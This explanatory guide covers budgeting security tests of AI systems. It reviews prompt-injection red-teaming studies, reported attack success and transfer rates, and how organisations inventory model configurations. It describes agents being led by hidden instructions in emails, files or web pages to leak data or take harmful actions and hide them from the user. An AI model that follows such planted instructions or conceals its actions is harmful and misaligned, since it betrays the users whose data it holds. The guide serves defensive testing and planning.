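# Budgeting AI security tests across several models, environments and versions

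## Security testing of AI systems and what drives its cost

In a security test of an AI system, testers attack the system to find out what a real attacker could make it do. This is commonly called red-teaming. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, where red pieces stood for the enemy. American military simulations kept the colour during the Cold War, and the National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s. The paper's working definition of AI red-teaming is structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation.

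An organisation can price a single security test like any other bounded project. The expense comes from repetition, because an organisation that runs several models in several settings, and updates them every few months, has to redo some of the work for each combination of model, setting and version. Other work serves all the combinations at once, so the organisation has to budget for the two separately.

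### The parts of a test

An email assistant built on a language model can read a user's inbox, summarise messages and send replies. Anyone can email the user, so anyone can put text in front of the model. If a stranger's message contains hidden instructions and the assistant follows them, the stranger controls a program with access to the user's mail. This attack, which hides instructions in material an AI system reads, is called prompt injection. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that such systems are vulnerable because they generally combine the developer's trusted instructions and untrusted data into one input. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least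 one attack succeeded against every model.

Testers start from a threat model, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines as a description of the system, its relevant vulnerabilities and the contexts in which they might arise. In CSET's threat model for an email assistant, the assistant can read, write and send mail and see private company data. Attackers with some knowledge of the system could get it to follow hidden instructions and leak that data. The threat model determines which attacks are in scope and what counts as harm. CSET compares choosing one to a bank hiring a team to break into its own vault. The team would use lockpicks to test against burglars or personnel files to test against con artists. With the wrong equipment, it may find nothing and leave the bank falsely reassured.

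The test targets a configuration, which is one exact combination of model version, scaffold, environment, safeguards and settings. The scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a loop of steps. The environment is where the model works, including its tools, data, permissions and users. A safeguard is a protection around or inside the model, such as a filter, a permission limit or refusal training. Adding a stricter mail filter in front of the email assistant creates a different configuration, even though the model is the same.

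An attempt is one attack run once against one configuration. Testers can replay a stored set of known attacks, or they can do a fresh search for new attacks on the configuration they are testing. A reduced test uses only replay, and a full test uses both. How well replay can substitute for fresh search depends partly on the transfer rate, which is the share of attacks successful on one configuration that also work on another.

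A grader decides whether each attempt succeeded. For the email assistant, a short program can often do this. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people made 461,640 attempts on a simulated email assistant. An attempt succeeded if the hostile email reached the model, the defence failed to detect it, and the assistant called its send-email tool with the right contents. Software can check all three conditions from the records. When the harm is in the wording of an answer, the grader has to be another model or a person. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, code is fast and cheap but brittle, model graders handle nuance but cost more and need calibration against human judgement, and human graders set the standard but are slow and expensive.

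Grading errors matter most when successful attacks are rare. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed a set of human-written attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The grader recorded one success, but human inspection showed that this was a grading error, so the true count was zero.

Testing ends with a report, whose main figure is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, warn that a rate from one session may not reproduce, because models do not give the same output every time. They suggest basing the benchmark figure on several successive runs. It also helps to check what the rate counts. In one of their experiments, Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as broken if at least one attack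 on it works, which gives a higher rate than counting single attempts.

Official guides divide the process differently but keep the same order. Japan AISI's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* has three stages, from planning through attacks to reporting and improvement plans. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a software-security foundation, has eight phases and ends with remediation. The general approach in OWASP's *AI security testing* ends with a retest after the fixes, so even a test that goes well can lead to a second one.

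### Bare models and deployed systems

A tester can attack a model directly or attack the finished product with its filters, tools and permissions in place, and the results can differ a lot. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on Microsoft's experience with both kinds of test. They warn that attacks that work on a bare model may fail against the product built on it, and that tests that ignore the input filters, databases and other ordinary software will miss weaknesses that attackers can use.

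OpenAI's own figures illustrate the first error. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in simulated scenarios. Wallace and colleagues note that even this rate overstates what real attackers would achieve, because the set-up left out system-level protections. The email assistant illustrates the second error. A bare model has no mailbox and cannot send email, so testing it cannot show whether a hostile email gets private data out of the company.

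OWASP therefore advises testers to send attacks through the system's own interface, so that they pass through its filters, and to use the same model versions, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. This is sound advice, but it is expensive because each test of a deployed system covers only one configuration, and the same model version can be deployed in many. The main phase of the LLMail-Inject contest combined four retrieval scenarios, five defences and two models, which made 40 targets for a single simulated email assistant.

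### Manual and automated red-teaming

In manual red-teaming, people write the attacks, read the responses and adapt. Automated red-teaming uses software for some or all of this work, often with one model attacking and another grading. Srivastava and colleagues describe manual work as slow, costly and hard to repeat often. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that fully manual testing became impractical for Microsoft's team as products grew in number and scope, so the team built its own software, PyRIT, to help.

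Much of the saving from automation comes from reducing tedious setup work. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that testers spend more time connecting attacks and scorers than probing the target. The paper's automated system ran 674 attacks and 7,727 trials against one Meta model in about three hours. The system's developers ran this test themselves, so the figure is better read as a favourable case than a typical one.

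Automated attackers can be more effective than people as well as cheaper. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red had a much higher average success rate than the human red-teamers. But Wallace and colleagues note that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) likewise describes manual work as critical for finding new attack vectors. The two methods also tend to be used on different systems. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that instructions for human exercises typically concern non-agentic systems with a prompt-based interface, while instructions for automated ones cover many kinds of system through programming interfaces. For a system like the email assistant, a sensible plan is therefore to automate most of the tests and keep some paid hours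 for people, which reduces staff costs but does not eliminate them.

### What an organisation pays for once, and what it pays for again

Some costs serve every test. The organisation assembles a library of attacks, builds or adapts the software that runs them, and calibrates its graders against human judgement. Bousetouane (2026), in *Human-on-the-Bridge*, builds a whole method on this: experts write the traps, scoring guidelines and audit rules in advance, and software then applies them to many agents and versions. His own study reused such material across 47 configurations, with ten runs of 50 turns each. (He is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, and his method runs on the ProofAgent software.)

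An attack library needs updating after it is built, because its attacks become outdated. When CAISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest attack that red-teamers developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. A planner who doesn't update the library will get falsely reassuring results, so the shared cost in a yearly budget should include that year's upkeep.

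Other costs arise once per environment. Testing the email assistant safely requires building a realistic copy of its surroundings: a mailbox full of invented messages, a send tool that works but delivers to nobody, and a way to insert hostile mail. OWASP notes that inserting the mail may require a dedicated testing interface, so that the attack follows the same route as real untrusted data. CAISI started with AgentDojo, a free framework that simulates four environments (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking), and its technical staff still spent several days fixing bugs and adding to it. A company that has to copy its own internal systems should expect more work.

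The remaining costs recur every time anyone tests a configuration. Staff connect the target, check that it behaves normally, review doubtful results and write the report. The target model and the grader run on every attempt. Published figures often cover only some of these costs. The dollar totals in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a cost study of security agents, include model calls and paid lookups but exclude infrastructure and analysts' review time. Such totals are reasonable for comparing agents, but a budget based on them would leave out staff costs.

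The recurring cost of running tests can be much higher than the one-off cost of creating them. *SecProbe* (2026) tests how well coding agents handle security vulnerabilities. It doesn't attack the agents, but its costs have the same structure as those of tests that do. *SecProbe* projects about $226 in model costs to generate 353 tasks, and about $5,000, some 22 times as much, to run each task once on 18 configurations (nine models under two scaffolds).

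### The cost formula

These costs combine into a yearly budget, B:

**B = F + eE + R × C × (s + n × k × u)**

The table defines each term and gives an invented value for a small company with three models and two environments, which makes six configurations. The values are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple, not market prices. The last column shows the yearly budget if that term alone doubles.

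| Term | Meaning | Example | Budget if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | shared cost: attack library, test software, grader calibration | $20,000 | $74,000 |
| e | number of environments | 2 | $64,000 |
| E | cost of building one test environment | $5,000 | $64,000 |
| R | test rounds a year | 4 | $78,000 |
| C | configurations tested in each round | 6 | $78,000 |
| s | staff cost per configuration tested | $500 | $66,000 |
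| n | number of attacks | 100 | $66,000 |
| k | repeats of each attack | 5 | $66,000 |
| u | price of one attempt with its grading | $1 | $66,000 |

A test round is one pass of testing over the chosen configurations, usually triggered by a scheduled date or a change. In the example, each configuration gets 100 × 5 = 500 attempts, which cost $500. Staff time adds another $500, so each test costs $1,000. Four rounds a year over six configurations make 24 tests, which cost $24,000. The shared cost adds $20,000 and the two environments add $10,000, so the starting budget is $54,000.

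F and eE are added separately, so doubling both raises the budget by $30,000, the sum of the two individual increases. The terms after them multiply R by C. Doubling either one alone raises the budget by $24,000, but doubling both raises it by $72,000, because the company now runs 96 tests instead of 24. If the company also doubles the repeats, three decisions that each looked modest bring the total to $174,000, more than three times the starting figure.

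A new environment adds both a build cost and more configurations to test. The table doesn't show the added configurations because it holds C fixed. A third environment costs $5,000 to build. If all three models work in it, it also adds three configurations, each tested four times a year, for another $12,000. A fourth model needs no new environment and adds only two configurations, which cost $8,000 to test.

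Inside the bracket, cheaper models lower u, while better shared software can lower s. If the price of an attempt falls from $1 to 10 cents, the attempts for one configuration cost $50 instead of $500, but the yearly budget falls only from $54,000 to $43,200. Staff time then makes up $12,000 of the $13,200 left in the multiplied part, so further price cuts can save at most $1,200 a year. Better shared software might save more. If an extra $6,000 in F cuts s from $500 to $200, it pays for itself after 20 tests. This company runs more than that in a year, but a company with two configurations would not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) expects automation and spreading the initial investment to make outside audits cheaper too, but adds that higher stakes may justify more spending on computing and cancel the savings.

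The formula uses the same s, n, k and u for every configuration, but a full test needs more staff time and more attempts than a reduced one. A planner who mixes the two needs to calculate the multiplied part separately for each group and add the results. A retest after a fix counts as another round for the configurations it covers. B excludes the cost of fixes and of any attack that gets through. C is the number of configurations the organisation chooses to test, which can be far fewer than it runs.

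## Listing the configurations that might need a test

The cost formula takes the number of configurations, C, as given. To find C, an organisation needs an inventory of the AI systems it runs. Compiling the inventory mostly means reading usage records and settings pages, and requires no test attacks.

### What to record

Usage records are the best place to start, because staff surveys reveal only what people remember building. Providers log requests by API key, the credential a program uses to identify itself, so each key can be traced to a program and usually to an owner. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains how to download a file of usage by key and model. Customers of Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, can query the model version behind each deployment. These records miss any model that the organisation reaches only through another company's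 product. A checklist from Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), based on guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, therefore includes pilots, agents built into purchased online software and agents in development pipelines.

Each deployment then gets a record. One for the email assistant might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and exact version | name in the code, version that answered, date of the check |
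| Scaffold | in-house mail agent, release 2.3 |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | version 14 |
| Tools and permissions | read the inbox, send mail to any address |
| Data sources, and who can write to them | inbox (anyone), address book (staff) |
| Safeguards | standard filter, no human approval before sending |
| Reasoning setting | low |
| Stage | production |
| Owner and model retirement date | head of office systems, 22 January 2027 |

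If users can switch a setting, each value they can choose needs its own record. NHIMG, a trade journal on machine identities, adds that an agent's access can change from task to task. The permissions entry should then show the most access the agent can ever obtain.

### Fixed and moving version names

The model name a program requests does not always lead to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a full model ID always refers to one fixed model. A name without a date can be either a fixed ID or a pointer. The ID claude-sonnet-4-6 is fixed, but claude-sonnet-4-5 was a pointer to the newest dated release of that version.

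Providers design some model names to point to different models over time. Google pointed gemini-flash-latest at one model on 21 January 2026 and at another on 19 May. It promises two weeks' notice by email before such a switch. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, OpenAI changed the model behind chat-latest on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use.

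A name that a provider describes as stable can also start to refer to a different model. In its documentation, Google says that stable models "usually don't change" and gives gemini-3.5-flash as its example. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for gemini-3.5-flash to gemini-3.6-flash. On the same day, it redirected gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, to gemini-3.8-flash. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, shows that requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash since 1 December. Programs that use the old names may keep working, so their owners can easily miss the change.

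On Foundry, the customer chooses one of three upgrade policies for each deployment: move when a new default version appears, move when the current version retires, or never move. A deployment set never to move stops working when its version retires. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default and updates the deployments that follow it within two weeks of the change.

A single name can also cover many models. Foundry's model router picks a model for each request from a pool that Microsoft maintains. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reports that one update added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to the pool and removed four older models. Customers on the default settings received the new pool without redeploying, but those who had chosen their own subset of models did not receive it. The list of configurations therefore needs one record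 for each model a router can choose. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so the organisation can check its list against real traffic.

A fixed name guarantees only that the model stays the same, and the model is just one part of a configuration. Anthropic keeps a model's weights constant under a given ID but may change the software around it, including safety classifiers. Those classifiers are safeguards, so the configuration can change while every name in the inventory stays the same. In a related case, OpenAI fixed an image-handling bug in two GPT-6 models on 25 September 2026 without renaming them, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

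Retirement dates belong in the inventory because they show when a configuration will disappear or turn into another one. The date depends on who supplies the model as well as who made it. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* set 1 May as the end date for Claude Opus 4 on Snowflake's data platform, six weeks before Anthropic itself retired the model. AWS's *Model lifecycle* refers Amazon Bedrock customers to each model's card for the notice period.

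| Service | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | at least 60 days | fail |
| OpenAI's API | at least 6 months for general models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | fail |
| Google's Gemini API | varies; at least 2 weeks for previews | fail or go to a newer model |
| Microsoft Foundry | varies by model | fail or go to a newer version, depending on the upgrade policy |
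| AWS Bedrock | stated on the model's card | fail |

Software can collect some of these dates automatically, since OpenAI's API includes shutdown dates in its model list. A customer's fine-tuned models retire along with the models they were based on. Anthropic says it has deprecated most models around a year after release. At that pace, an organisation with three models should expect about three replacements a year.

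### A company with 48 configurations

Consider an invented company, larger than the one in the cost formula. It has three models: large, medium and small. It uses them in four environments, which are the email assistant, a customer-support chat, a coding agent and a search tool for internal documents. It has two safeguard settings, standard and strict, and the strict one adds a filter that scans files arriving from outside. It also has two reasoning settings, low and high, which control how much the model works through a problem before answering. The number of possible configurations is

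**3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48**

Testing all of them four times a year would take 192 tests.

A fourth model would add 16 configurations, for a total of 64 configurations and 256 tests a year. A fifth environment would add 12, for totals of 60 and 240. A third reasoning setting would add 24, for totals of 72 and 288, even though it may look to staff like one more menu option. In general, adding one item to a list of m items raises the total by 1/m of its current value, so adding to the shortest list increases the total most. A new on-off option that applies everywhere, such as long-term memory, would double the total to 96 configurations and 384 tests a year.

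Replacing a model also temporarily raises the number of configurations. OpenAI advises customers to compare the old and new models on representative requests before they switch production traffic. While both are running, the company has four models and up to 64 configurations.

### Shortening the list without testing

Some of the 48 combinations cannot occur, some duplicate others, and some have no users. The company can remove these before spending anything on attacks.

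The inventory can leave out any combination that software prevents. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept "none" as a reasoning level. In the invented company, the small model has no high reasoning setting, which removes eight configurations. The coding agent will not start without the strict safeguards, which removes another five and leaves 35. A written policy against a combination is not enough reason to leave it out, because staff can break the policy. Before a combination is removed, someone should try it and confirm that it fails.

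Two configurations can be merged if they differ only in ways that an attacker cannot reach or exploit. There are four questions to ask:

- Does the same model version answer, at the same reasoning setting?
- Can outsiders put text in front of the model by the same routes?
- Can the system take the same actions, with the same permissions and equally sensitive data?
- Do the same safeguards apply, at the same points and with the same strictness?

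One test can cover both configurations if every answer is yes and their scaffolds and system prompts match, apart from details such as a department's name. The scaffold and system prompt have to match because they affect how outside text reaches the model and what the model does with it.

The two safeguard settings for the company's document search pass this test. The search accepts no files from outside, so the strict setting's extra filter never runs and the two settings behave the same. Merging them removes five configurations and leaves 30. Two copies of the email assistant in different offices would also pass if only their logos and billing accounts differed. A copy for the finance department that can approve invoices would fail, even with the same model, mail and filters, because a successful attacker could do more with it.

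Merging two configurations that differ is a more serious mistake than keeping two equivalent ones apart, because it can leave a weakness that no test will find, rather than just wasting a test. Doubtful pairs should therefore stay separate, at least until the organisation has measured how much they differ. A merged row should list every deployment it covers, so that someone asks the four questions again when one of them changes.

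The company can also remove unused configurations. Suppose usage records show that nobody has used the large model in the support chat for three months. Removing it from that environment eliminates four configurations, which leaves a final count of 26. The company has to delete the deployment or block access to it, because marking it as retired in a spreadsheet does not stop an attacker. *Control 3.1 — Verification & Testing Playbook (Inventory Integrity)*, a guide to checking agent inventories, lists a known type of error in which agents are marked as decommissioned but still respond.

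| Environment | All combinations | After deletions | After merging | After retiring unused ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Support chat | 12 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Coding agent | 12 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Document search | 12 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 48 | 35 | 30 | 26 |
| Tests at four a year | 192 | 140 | 120 | 104 |

The company has cut 88 tests a year without running an attack. If it still can't afford full tests of the remaining 26 configurations, it has to choose among them.

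### When staging can stand in for production

Many organisations keep a staging copy of each system for trying out changes before release. Attacking this copy is safer than attacking production because a successful attack on it does not leak real mail. Counting both staging and production would double the list, so it helps to know when a test of one can cover the other.

A test in staging can replace one in production if both environments have the same model version, scaffold, prompt and safeguards, and their tools have the same permissions. The test can use invented messages and a dummy send tool, as long as the tool looks the same to the model as the real one and returns the same kind of reply.

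Staging and production often differ in their permissions. If the staging assistant can only read mail, a test there cannot show whether an attacker could make the production assistant send it. Their data can differ too. An attack on the document search works only if the search retrieves the hostile document, which is much more likely among 50 test files than among 200,000 real ones, so staging would overstate the risk. Staging would understate the risk if its mailbox received no outside mail, because the attacker's route would be missing.

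The model versions can also differ between staging and production. Each Microsoft deployment has its own upgrade policy, so staging may move to a new version while production stays on the old one. The versions can differ even when the policies are identical, because on Microsoft's cloud for US government customers, a deployment does not upgrade automatically if the new version is unavailable in its region. Testers should check the version in both environments on the day of the test.

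A development copy usually differs too much from production to be tested in its place, but it may need its own row. For example, an experimental agent with a real password and web access can be attacked even while it is still in development.

### What inventories tend to miss

Internal agents are easy to forget, especially small automations whose authors have moved on. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make, a service for automating office workflows, that automations using two older Claude models would fail after that date. Such a failure at least alerts someone that the automation exists. If the provider instead redirects requests to a newer model, a forgotten agent keeps running with its old permissions and a model that nobody chose for it. Searching usage records for keys with no current owner, or with a few requests every night, can uncover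 these agents.

Teams also often leave fallback models off the list. Microsoft advises organisations to keep a tested fallback deployment available for each production application. The fallback takes over the same tools and data when the main model is down, so it needs a security test as well as a check that it works. Older versions that a team keeps in case it has to undo an upgrade belong on the list for the same reason. If the invented company added a fourth model only as a backup for the email assistant, at low reasoning, it would add two configurations, one for each safeguard setting. Using that model everywhere would add 16.

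Models inside bought software are harder to track because the vendor controls the version. Retell AI (2026), which sells software for building AI phone agents, told customers it would automatically move them off one Claude model and three Gemini models on 25 May 2026. Some products let the customer prevent automatic changes. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, short names such as "sonnet" and "opus" select the latest version unless an administrator specifies an exact one.

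A buyer should ask each vendor which model the product uses, whether the customer can lock the model version, and how much notice the vendor gives before changing it. If the vendor won't name the model, the inventory should record the product's own version and mark the model as unknown. That row cannot be merged with any other, because nobody can confirm that both configurations use the same model.

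## What carries over from one model or environment to another

The invented company has cut its list to 26 configurations. If testing one configuration showed how well the others would withstand attacks, the company could run only a few tests. In prompt injection experiments, attacks often carry over from one model to another, mainly from models that are hard to attack to easier ones. A good test result does not carry over, because a model that resists attacks found on another model may still be vulnerable to new ones.

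### A competition with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the British and American government AI institutes. Competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. CAISI's figure of more than 250,000 attempts comes from the same competition.

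In 18 of the scenarios, an agent calls software tools, for example to sort email. Another 15 use a coding agent, and 8 use an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. In each scenario the agent is partway through an ordinary task, and the attacker controls one piece of outside material the agent reads, such as an email, a file or a web page. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for. Real attackers usually know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the participants' success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn.

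For most attempts to succeed, the agent had to take the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. Software checked the action, and a model judged the reply. Requiring concealment roughly halved the success rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from about 16% of attempts to 8.5%. A company that counts any leaked email as a breach, hidden or not, can therefore expect higher rates than the competition's.

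That 8.5% was the highest rate of any model. The lowest was 0.5%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had low rates. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. (These counts leave out a four-scenario pilot.)

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its security. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often (8.5% against 4.8%). Across all the models, the correlation between ability and attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more. The labs have released several newer generations of models since the competition, so its patterns are now more useful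 to a planner than its exact rates.

Success also varied with the type of agent. It was 4.82% for tool use, 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Two models did not follow this order, because their weakest setting was computer use. For Opus 4.5 the rate was 1.1% in computer use and 0.6% in tool use. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 16.2% and 8.9%. (The paper's text calls Opus the only exception, but its own figures show a larger gap for Gemini.)

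These exceptions mean that testing each model in one environment and estimating the rest can give misleading results. Across all models, the computer-use rate was about two-thirds of the tool-use rate. Applying that ratio to Gemini's tool-use rate gives an estimate of 5.8% for computer use, but the actual rate was nearly three times as high.

### Rerunning successful attacks on other models

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine from each model-scenario pair. They ran each attack once on 15 models: the original 13, Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of Kimi K2 without thinking mode. Four of the models cannot read images, so those four received only the 2,449 attacks that do not require images.

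How well an attack carried over depended heavily on the model it came from. Qwen3 VL 235B, listed in the table, is an open model from Alibaba. It was the easiest target in the reruns, where 53% of all the attacks worked on it.

| Attacks first found on | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | up to 69% |
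| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded in at least 44% of tries against every other model. None of the 276 attacks that beat Qwen worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a weakness common to many models to get past strong safety training, while simpler attacks are enough against a weak model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier Gray Swan competition with 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, also reports that attacks on more robust models carried over better. It found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

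The average result of a replay therefore depends on what is in the library. Participants found only 44 of the 2,679 attacks on Opus 4.5, and more than half on five other models. When replayed against Opus, the whole library succeeded 2.5% of the time, or about 67 times. The 44 attacks found on Opus made up less than 2% of the library but produced at least 22 of those successes, about a third. Without them, the success rate would have been 1.7% or lower.

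Replaying a library is also a quick way to compare two versions of a model. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model somewhat, because the library includes 344 attacks that participants found on 2.5 Pro and none found on 3 Pro. But even if all 344 worked again, the older model's rate on the remaining attacks would be about 37%, so Gemini 3 Pro clearly resists these attacks better. The replay doesn't measure how well Gemini 3 Pro would resist people attacking it directly, since nobody in the competition did.

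The only direct comparison of thinking modes is for Kimi K2, where the attacks worked 30% of the time with thinking on and 35% with it off. The real benefit of thinking may be a little larger, because the library includes attacks that participants had found on the thinking version, which should have raised that version's rate. Other evidence also suggests a small effect. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra with an attacker that got ten tries at each test case. The attacker succeeded at least once in 48.4% of cases at low reasoning effort and in 43.6% at high effort. The 2025 competition found a slight benefit for one Claude model and almost none for OpenAI's o3-mini. The invented company can therefore expect the low and high reasoning settings of one model to differ much less than two models from different developers.

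Some attacks failed when replayed on the model they had originally worked against. On the Claude and GPT models, up to half failed. A single failed replay is therefore weak evidence, and testers need to repeat each attack before drawing strong conclusions from a failure.

The competition has other limits. Participants chose their own targets, and the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity. However, each model faced a similar number of attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between that number and the success rate. Participants could also take an idea that worked on one model and adapt it for another. Attacks developed this way are more likely to work on both models, so the transfer rates may be too high. The organisers also asked providers to turn off any extra filters, so the results describe models inside simulated agents, not complete products.

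### Why studies disagree about transfer

Published transfer rates range from almost zero to above 90%. The studies differ in how robust their target models are, how they produced the attacks and how they define transfer.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail and LinkedIn. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted link or button. Success rates ranged from 13% on GPT-5 to 43% on DeepSeek-R1. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on another model, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

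This looks like the pattern in the competition, but TRAP ran the same 630 fixed attacks on every model, so its transfer rate measures overlap. Of those attacks, 80 succeeded against GPT-5, 273 against DeepSeek-R1, and 71 against both. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. The percentages differ only because DeepSeek-R1 failed more often. The models' failures are still related, since only about 35 attacks would have succeeded against both if the failures were unrelated.

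The same arithmetic must explain part of the competition's result, because any attack has a better chance against a weaker model. But attacks that beat a robust model are also better material for a shared library. On Gemini 3 Pro, the attacks from Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time, compared with 16% for the library as a whole.

Some attacks rarely work outside the model family they were developed on. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used software to optimise attacks with full access to the internals of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then tested successful attacks on seven other models. The attacks succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks like these seem to exploit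 details of one model family, which makes them a poor choice for a library used to test models from several developers.

At the other extreme, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that hostile web pages tuned against one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, usually worked on two other open models. Pages that succeeded against Qwen worked 84% to 95% of the time on average against Gemma-4-12B and Muse-Glimmer-30B. But all of these agents may be easy to attack. Even before any tuning, the pages worked against the undefended Qwen agent about 90% of the time. High transfer among such models is weak evidence that the pages would work on a robust one.

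Two studies of skill files, the instructions an agent loads to learn a particular task, also reach different results. In *SkillJect* (2026), attacks made for one model partly worked on others but worked best after being refined for the target. The paper suggests the gap comes from differences in safety training and in how cautiously the models use tools. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports much higher transfer rates, between 79% and 97%, and attributes them to attacks that depend on how the agent's task works rather than on one model's quirks.

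These results are reasonably consistent. An attack carries over easily if it doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities and the new target is no more robust than the old one. A planner using a published transfer rate should check both conditions and how success was defined. It is much easier to make an agent click once, as in TRAP, than to make it take a specific harmful action and hide it, as in the competition.

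### Moving attacks between environments

The company also wants to know whether attacks found on its email assistant will be useful against its support chat. The competition suggests that some might be, since one group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But the methods with the highest success rates differed almost entirely between tool use, coding and computer use, so a library built on one kind of agent will probably miss the best attacks on another.

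Attacks seem to carry over to new environments less well when the target model is more robust. Hofer and colleagues had one model practise writing general-purpose attacks in three simulated environments (office work, banking and team chat) and left out a fourth, travel booking. Against Qwen3-4B, the attacks worked almost as well in the travel environment. Against GPT-5, they still worked on new tasks in the three familiar environments but never succeeded in travel. A tester who replayed them only in the travel environment would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 was safe from them.

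Yin and colleagues found a similar drop with a different method. They trained an attacker on software-development tasks involving the code-hosting site GitHub, then tested it on GPT-6-Luna, a model it had not trained against. With ten tries per case, it succeeded in 80% of GitHub cases, 47% of everyday-task cases and 15% of shopping cases. On DeepSeek-v4-flash, a weaker target, it succeeded in at least 94% of cases in each category.

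Small details of an environment can matter as much as its general type. Korgul and colleagues tested three open models on a copy of a professional-networking site. Attacks worked 52% of the time when placed in the "About" section of a profile but 4% of the time in a random post. In a separate experiment on a calendar site, adapting the attacks slightly to the user's task raised the average success rate across six models from 3.3% to 18.6%. The calendar experiment was small, but it suggests that testers should adapt stored attacks to each new environment before concluding that the attacks don't work there.

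### Reusing a trained attacker

An organisation can also reuse the program that writes the attacks. OpenAI's attacking model, GPT-Red, is one such program, and several research groups have trained smaller ones. Running such a model against a new configuration counts as fresh search because it writes new attacks for that target. It is still unclear whether the model has to be retrained for each new configuration.

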